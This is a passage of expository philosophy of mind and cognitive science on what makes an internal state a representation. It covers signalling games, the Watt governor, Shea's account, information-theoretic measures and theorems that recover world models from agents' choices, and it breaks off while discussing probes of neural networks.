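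Costly signals cause a different problem. In some versions of the Philip Sidney game, needy senders always signal and healthy ones never do, but signalling is so costly that both parties would be better off without it. This is an equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The signal is perfectly reliable and the donor acts on it, but it has no functional content, because that requires someone to do better than they would without signalling. On Birch's account, the signal still means that the sender is needy, which is more plausible. Shea and colleagues suggest that comparing the equilibrium with nearby arrangements, instead of with no signalling, might solve the problem.

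### Senders and receivers inside one organism

Philosophers since Grice have usually explained signals by the beliefs and intentions of the people who use them. Birch raises the possibility of reversing this and explaining mental representation as signalling inside an organism. The senders would be sense organs or the cells they connect to, and the receivers muscles or other parts that act. Shea's *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors* was a contribution to a 2012 symposium on this kind of signalling.

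The model applies to one part of an organism affecting another only if the receiver has more than one possible response and its response depends on the signal. The magnetic bacterium's compass doesn't meet these conditions. The bacterium's oxygen sense is a better candidate, since its flagella reverse when there is too much or too little oxygen. Whatever carries the effect from the sensor to the flagella could count as a signal.

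Something must also adjust the sender and receiver according to how well they work together. Natural selection can do this over generations, and learning can do it within a lifetime. The rule in the urn model requires only that each party become more likely to repeat what it did before a success, and connections between cells could plausibly follow a similar rule. A thermostat has a sensor and a heater but no such process of its own, so any functional content its states have must come from the engineers who designed it.

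The parts of one organism usually survive or die together, so their interests rarely conflict. False signals inside an organism are therefore more likely to be mistakes than deceptions. But common interests don't guarantee a perfect code, as partial pooling shows. An animal could use one internal state for two situations that it would do better to distinguish, because its ancestors got stuck with that arrangement.

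In a signalling system, the receivers' responses explain why the signal continues to correlate with the state. If receivers began to ignore the signal, selection would stop favouring senders who used it correctly, and mutation could gradually destroy the code. A tree's rings, by contrast, would go on matching its age even if nobody ever counted them. As with the beavers' tail slaps, the receivers' responses also explain why the signal represents the state and not the reverse.

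The simplest games still don't fully determine a signal's content. One lantern could be a report that the British are coming by land or an order to defend the road, since each route is always paired with the same response. The two readings can be distinguished if the receiver can use the signal in more than one way. Suppose that on some nights the receiver has no troops and responds to one lantern by warning the farms along the road. An order to defend the road would explain only what the receiver does when there are troops, while a report that the British are coming by land explains both responses.

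## What a state has to do to count as a representation

Paul Revere's lanterns are signals partly because somebody responds to them. But inside an organism or a machine, nearly every part responds to some other part. Pulling a gun's trigger moves the firing pin, which sets off the cartridge, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. If use inside a system turns a correlation into a representation, it must be a kind of use that the firing pin lacks.

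### Ramsey's demand

Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, imagines a scientist who proposes a representational theory of disease. The "representations" turn out to be viruses and bacteria, doing what everyone already thought they did. They explain why people fall ill, but calling them representations adds nothing to the explanation. Ramsey concludes that a state counts as a representation only if it helps explain something by serving as a representation.

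Simple definitions tend to count too many things as representations. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed that X designates Y for some process if the process's behavior depends on Y when it takes X as input. Ramsey objects that this definition would wrongly make a cold beer designate his lunch, because how he digests the beer depends on what else he has eaten.

People who say that a system has representations usually explain some of its failures by saying that a representation was false. That explanation requires states that can be false. Scientists could define "representation" to include states that can't be false, but they couldn't then use those states to explain failures in this way.

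Ramsey criticizes the idea that a state represents whatever regularly sets it off. *Representation Re-construed* discusses two of his counterexamples, the firing pin and rusting iron, and tries to rescue the idea by limiting it to systems that people construe as organisms, which excludes the gun and the iron. But then whether a state represents anything depends partly on how somebody construes the system, as it did for the thermostat's as-if beliefs.

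### The Watt governor

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed while its load changes. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and raise the arms, which partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder compared the governor with a computer that measures the speed, checks it against the desired speed, calculates a change in steam pressure and adjusts the valve. The computer needs a figure that stands for the speed. Van Gelder argued that the governor does not need one, and that brains may be more like governors than computers. He gave four reasons against saying that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed. Bechtel (1998) replied to them in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*,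 and Hutson (2021) summarises the exchange in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*.

| Van Gelder's argument | Bechtel's reply |
|---|---|
| Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. | They say that the arms rise with the speed and that the valve responds to the arms, which treats the angle as standing in for the speed. |
| A correlation between angle and speed isn't enough. | There is more than a correlation, because the valve uses the angle. |
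| The angle lags behind the speed, so the two aren't even properly correlated. | During the lag the angle misrepresents the speed, and misrepresenting is a way of representing. |
| The angle and the speed affect each other continuously, which is too subtle for the idea of representation. | A representation can interact continuously with what it represents. |

The last two replies are convincing, since a fuel gauge can also lag behind the fuel level. The second reply is weaker, because the valve uses the angle only in the sense that a cartridge uses the firing pin. Hutson similarly notes that the arms physically force the valve shut instead of just carrying information to it. He suggests that the angle still counts as a representation if something quite different, such as an electrical signal, could have carried the same information, but an electrical signal could also replace the firing pin.

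*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* proposes a better test, which is to change the information a state carries without changing its causal role. Suppose an engineer changes the gears so that the spindle turns twice as fast for a given engine speed. The arms push the valve exactly as before, but the engine now settles at half the right speed. The relation between angle and speed therefore helps explain why the governor works. Unfortunately, the gun also passes this test. If somebody connected the firing pin to a door handle, the pin would set off the cartridge as before, but at the wrong times.

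Unlike the gun, the governor reaches the same result in many different circumstances, keeping the engine at the same speed whether the load is light or heavy. Even so, knowing that the arms rise with the speed and close the valve is enough to predict everything it does, including its mistakes during the lag. Bechtel himself doesn't find it a particularly interesting case of representation. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) redescribes the governor in the terms of the free energy principle, but this doesn't add to what the arms do.

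The roboticist Rodney Brooks concluded from simple systems that it is better to "use the world as its own model" (1991). His robots had layers of control that connected sensing directly to action, with no central model of their surroundings. People sometimes use the world this way too. Pezzulo and Sims (2021) point out in *Modelling ourselves* that a baseball player can catch a ball by moving so that its image stays still on the retina, without working out where the ball will land. Marstaller and colleagues accept that Brooks's approach reached the level of insects, but say it stalled on problems that require information about the past or about things the sensors can't currently detect.

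### Shea's account

Shea's account explains what the gun lacks and how much more a system can have than a governor does. Its two main requirements are that the system has what Shea calls a task function, and that its internal states stand in some relation to the world that explains how the system performs that function.

A task function is an outcome that meets two conditions. The system must produce the outcome robustly, from a range of starting points and circumstances. It must also do so for one of these reasons: natural selection favoured the outcome, learning reinforced it, it helped the individual to survive, or somebody designed the system to produce it. A governor meets both conditions. Swampman has no task functions when he first appears, but he gets them once his behaviour has helped to keep him alive.

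A state's relation to the world can be a correlation. For example, a simplified version of Shea's toy device has to stop at a charging point 10 metres along a line. A counter adds 1 each time the wheel turns, and each turn normally moves the device 1 metre, so the count correlates with how far the device has moved. When the battery runs low, another part subtracts the count from 10 and turns the wheel that many more times.

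Suppose this happens after 7 turns, but the wheel slipped on 2 of them. The device is then only 5 metres along the line. It calculates 10 − 7 = 3, rolls another 3 metres and stops at 8 metres, 2 metres short of the charger.

The count correlates with both the number of turns and the device's position. It matches the number of turns, 7, so that relation can't explain the failure. It is wrong about the position by 2 metres, which is exactly how far from the charger the device stops. Matching the number of turns helps only because the turns usually match the distance. Shea's rule is to choose the relation that directly explains success, so the count represents the position, and in this case it misrepresents it.

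The count's content also depends on how the device uses it. A counter that started at 10 and went down by 1 at each turn would work just as well if the other part turned the wheel that number of times. A count of 3 would then represent a position 7 metres along the line. The mutual information is the same for both codes, but the device's success depends on using the right one.

The other relation Shea allows is structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. In a rat's hippocampus, cells that fire at neighbouring places tend to activate each other. Before the rat sets off, these cells can fire in sequence along a possible route. Suppose food is two steps from the nest through place A, and three steps through places B and C. Activity that starts at the nest's cell reaches the food's cell first through A's cell, so the rat goes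 through A. If somebody has just put a barrier between A and the food, the link between A's cell and the food's cell remains, and the rat runs into a dead end. The link misrepresents the passage as open, which explains the wasted trip.

Structural correspondences are as easy to find as correlations. Anyone can assign the rat's five places to five pebbles on a beach and call two pebbles "joined" if their places are next to each other, and this relation will mirror the layout of the maze. Shea excludes such cases by requiring that the system's own processes be sensitive to the relation and that this sensitivity help the system perform its task. The rat's brain is sensitive to the links between its cells because activity spreads along them, while nothing on the beach depends on which pebbles we call joined.

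The same requirement gives a less obvious result for honeybees. Their dances vary systematically with the distance to nectar, so the set of dances mirrors the set of distances. But a bee follows one dance at a time and doesn't compare it with others. In Shea's view, its success in finding nectar therefore depends on the correlation between each dance and a location, not on the structure of the whole set.

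### Maps and detectors

Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski give structural correspondence a more central role. They argued in 2017 that an internal structure's similarity to its target can be a cause of the system's success, because changing the similarity changes how well the system acts. They distinguish such structures from detectors, which Ramsey thinks are only relays.

The philosopher Robert Cummins describes a toy car that steers through a maze by means of a pin moving along a slot in a card. The slot has the same shape as the route. Straightening a bend in the slot makes the car hit the wall at the corresponding bend in the maze, and turning the card over makes the car turn the wrong way at the first corner. Another car might get through the same maze by steering away from any wall it touched, as one of Rodney Brooks's robots might, but nothing inside that car would have the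 shape of the maze.

Alex Morgan objected that detectors have structure too. The governor's possible angles mirror the engine's possible speeds, since a higher angle always goes with a higher speed. This is true, but the valve responds to only one angle at a time, like the bee that follows one dance. The slot has all its bends at once, and their order determines the order in which the car turns. The distinction between maps and detectors therefore still holds, but it depends on how the system uses a structure as well as on the structure itself.

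Shea's account is broader because it also allows correlations to give states content. On his account, the device's count is a representation. The example supports him, since the count can be wrong and its error explains exactly where the device stops. A structure may also need correlations to determine what its parts represent. If the rat had two routes to the food, one through A and one through B, and both were two steps long, swapping A's cell with B's would leave every relation between the cells unchanged. The cell that represents A does so because it fires when the rat is at A, and likewise for B.

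### Working without the object

Many philosophers think that a representation must be able to guide a system when the thing it represents is absent. John Haugeland described a representation as standing in for something that the system can't currently perceive. Absence matters because contact with a wall can explain why a car turns while the wall is pressing against it. If the car turns correctly before it has touched anything, something inside it must be standing in for the wall.

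Pezzulo and Sims find that disputes over whether the free energy principle involves representations often depend on whether people make this demand. Some require only that a system's internal states be separate from what lies outside it, and by that standard one of two pendulums that swing in step represents the other. But an animal that is planning has to consider the results of actions it hasn't taken. Its senses can't yet supply observations of those results, so its model has to.

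Hutto and Myin argue that if perception and action don't involve representations, then reusing the same abilities offline doesn't either. Pezzulo and Sims reply that planning does more than repeat the same process, because the model takes the place of the environment. They are right that a state can acquire a new role, and if a state's role determines whether it is a representation, the new role is enough to make it one.

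However, strictly requiring the object to be absent excludes too much. A fuel gauge represents the level in a tank it is still connected to, and people normally see a cup while it is there. Absence isn't sufficient either, because tree rings outlast the weather that produced them. It is better to treat successful guidance in the object's absence as strong evidence of representation, since it rules out the simplest rival explanation.

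A related requirement is that a state shouldn't be tied to one response. Ward (2026) argues that a directive state, one that represents what to do, is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* opposes such requirements for sensory states, because a state with a single fixed response may still do its job by carrying information. The toy device supports this view, because we need to know what its count represents to explain where it stops, even though the count has only one use.

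### Egan's objection

Egan could accept all of this about the device and still deny that content explains anything. On her view, the essential thing a part of the brain does is compute a mathematical function, and it would compute the same function in other surroundings. For example, an early stage of vision that picks out sharp changes in its input would perform the same calculation if it were connected to the ears, so she treats the claim that it represents edges as a gloss on that calculation.

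We can explain the device's failure without the word "represents". The count was 7 but the device was 5 metres along the line, so it stopped 2 metres short. But this explanation still compares the count with the position, and for Shea the content consists in that relation. Shea and Egan disagree less about the explanation than about whether the system itself settles which comparison matters. The device does settle it, because only the position accounts for the missing 2 metres. Egan's view that content depends on the researcher's question is more plausible for the frog, where "food" explains one thing and "small, dark and moving" explains another.

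### Measuring more than correlation

These accounts need somebody to work out how a system operates. It would be convenient to have a number instead, such as the one Marstaller and colleagues use for what an agent's internal states add to its sensor readings. If E is the state of the environment, M the agent's internal state and S the state of its sensors, the measure is

R = I(E;M|S).

In the block-catching test, the agents moved along the bottom of a 20 × 20 grid while a block 2 or 4 units wide fell diagonally towards them. Each agent had a gap between its sensors, so only three of the eight possible readings revealed a block's size, and the agent had to compare readings from different moments.

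Each agent's controller was either an artificial neural network or a network of logic gates. Both kinds had 16 nodes, 10 of them internal. Marstaller and colleagues evolved populations of 100 controllers for 10,000 generations, with 200 runs for each kind, and scored every controller on all 80 possible starting conditions.

| | Logic gates | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Best result | 80 out of 80, in 18 of the 200 runs | 77 out of 80 |
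| Correlation between final score and R | 0.55 | −0.10 (not significant) |

In both kinds of network, the internal states held more information about the environment's state two steps earlier than about its present state, as expected of a memory. In the logic networks, the agent's movements also came to depend less on its latest sensor readings.

This is good evidence that the logic networks solved the task by remembering. The neural networks are a warning, however, because some scored very well and R didn't predict which ones would. R measures what an agent retains, and an agent may not use all of it. Suppose an agent had a switch that recorded which way the block was moving but was connected to nothing else. The switch could add up to 1 bit to R, but removing it wouldn't change what the agent did. Schossau, Adami and Hintze acknowledge in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution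 of Cognitive Systems* (2018) that an agent might represent a threat in this sense without responding to it. One can find idle nodes by forcing each node on or off and checking whether the score changes, as Marstaller and colleagues suggest, but that test is not part of R.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, build such a test into their measure. They count only information that helps a system keep existing, which they identify by scrambling the correlations between the system and its environment. Birds that have hidden food are more likely to starve if they are moved to a different forest, whereas rocks moved to different fields are no more likely to crumble.

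Suppose a bird hides its food at one of two sites, remembers the right one nine times in ten, and survives the winter only if it looks there first. Its memory carries 0.531 bits about the food and it has a 90% chance of surviving, compared with 50% if somebody scrambles the memory. A bird that always flew to the other site would have the same 0.531 bits but only a 10% chance of surviving, so scrambling its memory would help it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow for this by letting the value of information be negative. (Their own measure of existence is how low the system's entropy stays, but they allow others.)

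The measure therefore distinguishes good from bad uses of the same information. But, like Skyrms's measure, it defines a state's content as a set of probabilities, so the bird's state isn't false even when the bird remembers the wrong site. The measure also leaves out anything that makes no difference to survival, such as most of what people know about chess.

| Account | Direction | Error | Particular content | Explanatory work |
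|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shea | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, explains success and failure |
| Structural correspondence in use | Yes | Yes | Often needs correlations too | Yes, explains success and failure |
| Egan | Set by the researcher | Yes, given a gloss | Varies with the question | Only as a gloss |
| Marstaller and colleagues | Only by choosing which part is the agent | No | No | Partly, shows what memory is available |
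| Kolchinsky and Wolpert | Only by choosing which part is the system | No | Probabilities only | Yes, explains survival |

### Information carried, usable and used

Neuroscientists and computer scientists often call a state a representation without checking whether anything uses it. Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels of representation: the state carries information, the information is usable, or the system uses it. They don't rank the levels, because each suits different research.

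A system can carry information without having it in a usable form. Suppose that two neurons each fire half the time, independently, and that a cat is present exactly when only one of them fires. Together they carry 1 bit about whether the cat is present, although neither carries any by itself. A later neuron that adds up their weighted outputs and fires above some threshold can be right for at most three of the four combinations, or 75% of the time. If an intermediate stage first responds whenever exactly one of the two neurons fires, the later neuron can always be right.

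The intermediate stage adds no information, since processing can only preserve information or lose it. We therefore can't explain what the stage is for by looking only at how much information each stage carries. Likewise, in vision, the retina already carries information about which objects are in view, but most of the brain couldn't use it in that form. The notion of carrying information is still useful for tracking what reaches each part of a system, and it requires no assumptions about the system's purpose.

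Studying usable information requires such assumptions, but it can show how a system might perform a task. This approach also allows for error. Part of the human brain responds strongly to faces, and people sometimes see a face in an electric socket. If faces and the socket both produce the same state there, and that state's task is to identify people, the socket has produced an error. But the information alone doesn't determine what the task is, or which formats later stages can read. For example, an encrypted file is usable only to someone with the key. Thobani requires that an agent be able to succeed by using a model's predictions, which also depends on the agent and the task.

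Researchers have to intervene on a system to find out what information it uses. Many parts of a monkey's nervous system may carry information about which way a field of dots is moving. Changing the activity of one area, MT, changes the monkey's judgement of the direction, which is evidence that the judgement depends on that area. Stimulating the human face area can make people see face-like things, and damage to it can impair face recognition. In artificial networks too, reading a variable with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it.

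An intervention may still not show what a state represents. Finding the region of the frog's brain that controls snapping didn't settle the content of that region's states, since a stroke could also disrupt snapping regardless of what they represent. To support a particular content, researchers have to show that changing the state in a specific way produces the behaviour that would suit that content, such as a snap at the place where the altered state represents the prey as being.

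If we look only at how a state is used now, we can also miss what matters for learning. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who has memorised the sound of a foreign phrase without knowing what it means. The stored sounds don't yet help this person understand or answer anyone, but they will once the person learns the language.

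## World models recovered from an agent's behaviour

Researchers can alter activity in a monkey's brain to find out what its judgements depend on, but with many systems they can observe only behaviour. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that anyone who can set a sufficiently capable agent different goals can work out from its choices how the agent's environment responds to actions.

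The term "world model" is ambiguous, as Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Researchers apply it to learned simulators and video generators, and some think that any policy implicitly contains a world model. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

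### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. The probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′ doesn't depend on earlier states or actions, and it never changes. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other.

A simple goal consists of a set of acceptable states or actions and a time (now, at the next step or eventually). Simple goals can form a sequence, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. The depth of a sequence is the number of goals in it, which is three in this example. A composite goal consists of several sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. Its depth is that of its longest sequence.

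The agent's policy is a rule that gives an action for each goal and each history of states and actions. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every composite goal of depth n or less,

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best chance that any policy could have.

If the best possible agent would reach a goal 40% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 36% of the time.

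### What a choice of lamp reveals

Suppose a robot works in a building with a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes. We don't know this figure, but we can give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It must switch on a green or a red lamp, then push the door ten times. If it chose green, the door must open more than k times, and if it chose red, at most k times. The robot can't affect how many of the ten pushes open the door, so an optimal robot chooses the lamp that matches the more likely outcome.

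| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The robot switches from green to red at k = 7, so we estimate that the door opens 7 times in 10. Any door that opens on between about 65% and 74% of pushes would give the same result, and we need goals with more pushes to get a finer estimate. We can recover the whole world model by repeating the questions for every state, action and next state, and we need to see only the robot's first move each time.

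The robot doesn't have to be optimal. With δ = 0.3, it can choose the less likely outcome only if that outcome is at least 70% as likely as the other. The less likely outcome is only 54% as likely at k = 6 and 62% at k = 7, so the robot still has to switch in the same place.

The lamps work like the bets in Wentworth's argument, where the hiker's choices revealed the probability of rain. But the hiker only had to estimate the weather, while the robot's choices reveal the effects of its actions.

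### How accurate the recovered model is

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because the lamp counts once and each push adds two goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result. In general, if P̂ is the estimate of P,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1 at depth n = 51, which allows 25 tries, and at most 0.01 at n = 5001, which allows 2,500. Even an agent with δ = 0.99, which might succeed only 1% as often as the best policy, would reveal the probability to within 0.1 if it maintained that rate up to n = 5001.

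The bound is less informative about rare events. At n = 51, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.001 can be as large as 0.006, so the recovered model could leave out a one-in-a-thousand accident.

Staying below a fixed failure rate is also hard as goals get deeper. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, its failure rate exceeds any given value below 1 at some goal depth. We therefore can't make the recovered model as accurate as we like by giving the same imperfect agent ever deeper goals.

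Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. In a 625-state maze, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on transitions that had passed the test. It often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch a pen and write on paper, and both lay on transitions that had failed. But the test requires the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate of it, so it can check an agent's model only where somebody already has a more accurate one.

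### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no world model of this kind. To have the best chance of opening a door at the next step, a robot only has to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. If the two work equally often, either choice is optimal, whether they work 1% or 99% of the time, so the robot's choices don't show, even roughly, how likely either is to work. With the lamps, the robot has to compare different results of the same action, which avoids this problem.

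### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
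|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the procedure still worked fairly well on average. Deeper goals barely helped with the least experienced agents, presumably because those agents had learned the wrong probabilities and the procedure accurately recovered what they had learned.

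However, each agent had been built to estimate the transition probabilities and plan with them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find an existing model, but it isn't evidence that an agent built without a model will acquire one.

### Randomized policies and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and can see the state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026) removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For an agent that randomizes, δ must be below 1/2. An agent that chose its lamp by tossing a fair coin would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, so it would meet the standard at δ = 1/2 even though its choices carry no information about the environment.

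With N tries, and therefore a depth of 2N + 1, the error is at most

√[2P(1 − P)L / N] + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, this gives 0.18 for 25 tries and 0.012 for 2,500, slightly worse than before.

The same bound holds when the agent can't fully see the state, even if every state looks the same to it and it can never tell where it is. This is possible because the goals concern the true states and have no time limit. For example, a robot in the dark only has to choose the right lamp. If it then wanders at random, it will eventually push the door as often as required, though it may not be able to tell that it has reached its goal.

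If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the result would fail in the extreme case where every state looks the same, because the best policies wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities and nobody could recover them. Cifuentes adds that penalizing slow agents might also make the result false. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a model of how observations change, but they assume that the environment can be reset so that the agent can face similar situations repeatedly.

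Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals. The goal "at most five openings in ten pushes" covers 638 different sequences of results, but choices between two single sequences, such as a run of successes and a run of failures of a different length, are enough.

### A policy in a lookup table

In these results, an agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that its policy determines one, to within the error bound, if we know that the agent is competent. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Their paper also appeared as *General agents need world models* (2025), but the proof doesn't show that an agent needs to consult a model when it acts.

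Even a lookup table can "contain" a world model in this sense. Suppose an engineer who knows every transition probability works out the best action for every goal and history up to some depth, and stores the answers in a table. A machine that looks up and performs the listed action has δ = 0, so we could recover the transition probabilities from its behaviour. But nothing in the machine predicts what an action will do, since the engineer made those predictions beforehand.

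*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* distinguishes agent behaviour, which means steering events towards some target, from agent structure, which might mean containing a planning module. A machine can behave like a very capable agent without having the structure of one.

One might reply that no such table could exist. The number of composite goals in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has more than 10²⁹ digits by Cifuentes's formula, even at depth 1. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* notes that a large enough table takes a longer program than computing the answers would, even with the most efficient encoding of its entries. An agent of realistic size that handled every goal would therefore need a more compact method.

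But the proof doesn't need every goal. With 25 tries for each of the 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, it needs only 50,000 first moves, plus directions for getting from each state to every other. All of this would fit in a small file. For each transition, the 25 answers are a run of greens followed by a run of reds, so it would be enough to store the point where they change. These 2,000 numbers would be close to a list of the transition probabilities. An agent under pressure to save space may therefore come to store something like a model, but the theorem doesn't require agents to save space.

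The table still has more than mutual information with its present environment, because its rows reflect what would happen after actions the machine hasn't taken. A camera has plenty of mutual information with its environment but can't pursue a goal. Success also depends on which answer goes with which goal. If somebody swapped red and green throughout the table, it would carry the same information, but at k = 3 the machine would choose an outcome with a 1% chance over one with a 99% chance, and so exceed any failure-rate limit below about 0.99. A constant policy, which can count as a model by Conant and Ashby's definition, would fail in the same way.

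The table doesn't store the door's chance of opening as a single number, which matters when the environment changes. Suppose the door gets stiffer and opens on only half of pushes. An agent that stored the figure 0.7 and planned with it could correct that one number, and all its choices involving the door would change. In the table, somebody would have to correct each affected row separately. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the theorem shows that the policy carries information about the environment, but not that the agent uses that information to make predictions.

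Richens and colleagues argue that a capable agent's internal activations must encode a world model, because its policy depends on them. This is only loosely true of a neural network. The procedure for recovering the model combines the agent's responses to many goals. While the agent pursues any one goal, its activations need to encode only what matters for that goal, so the complete model might never be present at one time.

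### Beliefs that fit the behaviour

The recovered model also can't be badly wrong about the transitions it covers, because the theorem assumes that the agent is competent. Older results called representation theorems, including one by the statistician Leonard Savage, assume consistency instead. If someone's preferences among actions are consistent enough, they act as if they assigned probabilities to events and chose whatever had the highest expected value. Those probabilities can be wrong. A gambler who consistently bets as if the door opened on 90% of pushes is assigning a probability of 0.9 to its opening, even if the true figure is 0.7.

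Savage's approach therefore allows for false beliefs, but it doesn't show that an agent has learned anything about the world. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to attribute a world model and a set of values even to an agent that acts purely at random. As a compromise, they suggest assuming that the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standard of its own world model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is true. If a robot switched lamps at k = 9, we would conclude that its model gives the door about a 90% chance of opening. But this assumes that the robot has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

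The robot might instead have an accurate model and be bad at planning. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can always construct a false world model under which the same behaviour would be good. They therefore draw no conclusions about transitions on which an agent performs poorly. As with Virgo and colleagues' thermostat, an observer can find beliefs that make sense of the behaviour, but here the observer can't tell from the behaviour whether the beliefs or the planning is at fault.

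### Adapting to a changed environment

An earlier theorem concerns agents that cope with changes to their environment rather than with new goals. Richens and Everitt (2024) show in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that such agents must have learned a causal model, which specifies what influences what and therefore what would happen if somebody intervened.

Suppose a sailor checks a barometer before deciding whether to stay in port, and knows that somebody has turned the needle to "low" by hand. A sailor who adapts well ignores the needle, because barometers don't cause storms. If they did, the sailor should stay in port. The needle could be equally well correlated with storms either way, so the correlation doesn't show whether barometers cause storms, but this sailor's response to the tampering does.

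The theorem has several conditions:

1. The agent makes a single decision, which doesn't affect the environment.
2. The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
3. The agent has an optimal policy for every change of a certain kind. These changes fix, shift or otherwise remap a variable's value without regard to the other variables, or mix such changes at random.

For almost all decision problems that meet these conditions, one can work out from the agent's policies the causal relations and probabilities of everything that influences its payoff. The exceptions require finely tuned parameters, for example when one variable affects only the spread of another and the payoff depends only on that other variable's average. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the recovered model has errors proportional to the shortfall and may omit weak causal links.

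Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If a barometer's needle and the weather change in the same step, an agent can know every transition probability without knowing which of the two affects the other. But even an agent that adapts to new environments may "contain" a model without understanding it. A sailor could carry a list of instructions for every kind of tampering with a barometer and follow it without understanding how barometers work.

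### What the agent has to remember

In each of these theorems, someone tells the agent its goal or how the environment has changed, and the model is recovered from how the agent's behaviour varies with that information. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that know their goal but have to discover the relevant facts about their environment. They prove that if two hidden conditions call for different actions in the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible under both must tend to arrive there with different memories depending on the condition.

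They tested this in a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork and the agent has to reach either the upper or the lower end. In some runs the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, which the agent can discover only by trying them. An agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, while three with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. When the agents with memory first reached the fork, a probe could not tell from their internal states whether the controls were swapped. When they came back after trying one branch, it was right at least 97% of the time. (Strictly, no agent can meet the theorem's condition here. The theorem compares it with an agent that already knows the controls, and on first reaching the fork it has no evidence about them.)

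Yamin and colleagues also prove that if a memory is good enough to predict how well each action would serve certain test goals, one can decode from it the likely next state after each action. This condition already assumes much of the conclusion, since the test goals are chosen so that one can work out the probabilities of the next state from their values. In the grid, a decoder using one agent's memory predicted the wrong next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position.

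These results are closer to showing an internal representation, because they concern a state that the agent carries and acts on. If somebody swapped the controls back after the agent had tried them, and the agent relied on its memory, it would go the wrong way, and its outdated memory would explain why. Yamin and colleagues read the agents' memories but didn't alter them, so their experiment doesn't establish that this difference in memory guides the agents at the fork.

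## Finding representations inside neural networks

Researchers can record every internal state of an artificial network, change any of those states, and run the network again on the same input, which they cannot do with a monkey's brain. This lets them investigate much of the philosophical question about representation experimentally.

### Training a probe

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns a list of numbers, its activations, into another list for the next layer. To find out whether a layer carries information about some variable, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the variable from the layer's activations. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman gives the example of a translation network whose input may be English or French. The probe receives the first layer's activations for each sentence and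 predicts the language. After each prediction, training adjusts the probe, but not the network, to reduce errors. If the trained probe predicts well on new sentences, the activations carry information about the language.

A probe's success shows only that it can decode the information from the layer. The layer may just store the words of the sentence, and the probe may have learned to recognize French from them. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes the extreme case, in which the "probe" is a powerful model attached to a network that plays a board game. The probe could extract the list of moves from the network and compute the board itself.

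In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this. Suppose a probe has to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of 45 labels, so "dog" might be number 17 wherever it occurs. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

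| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
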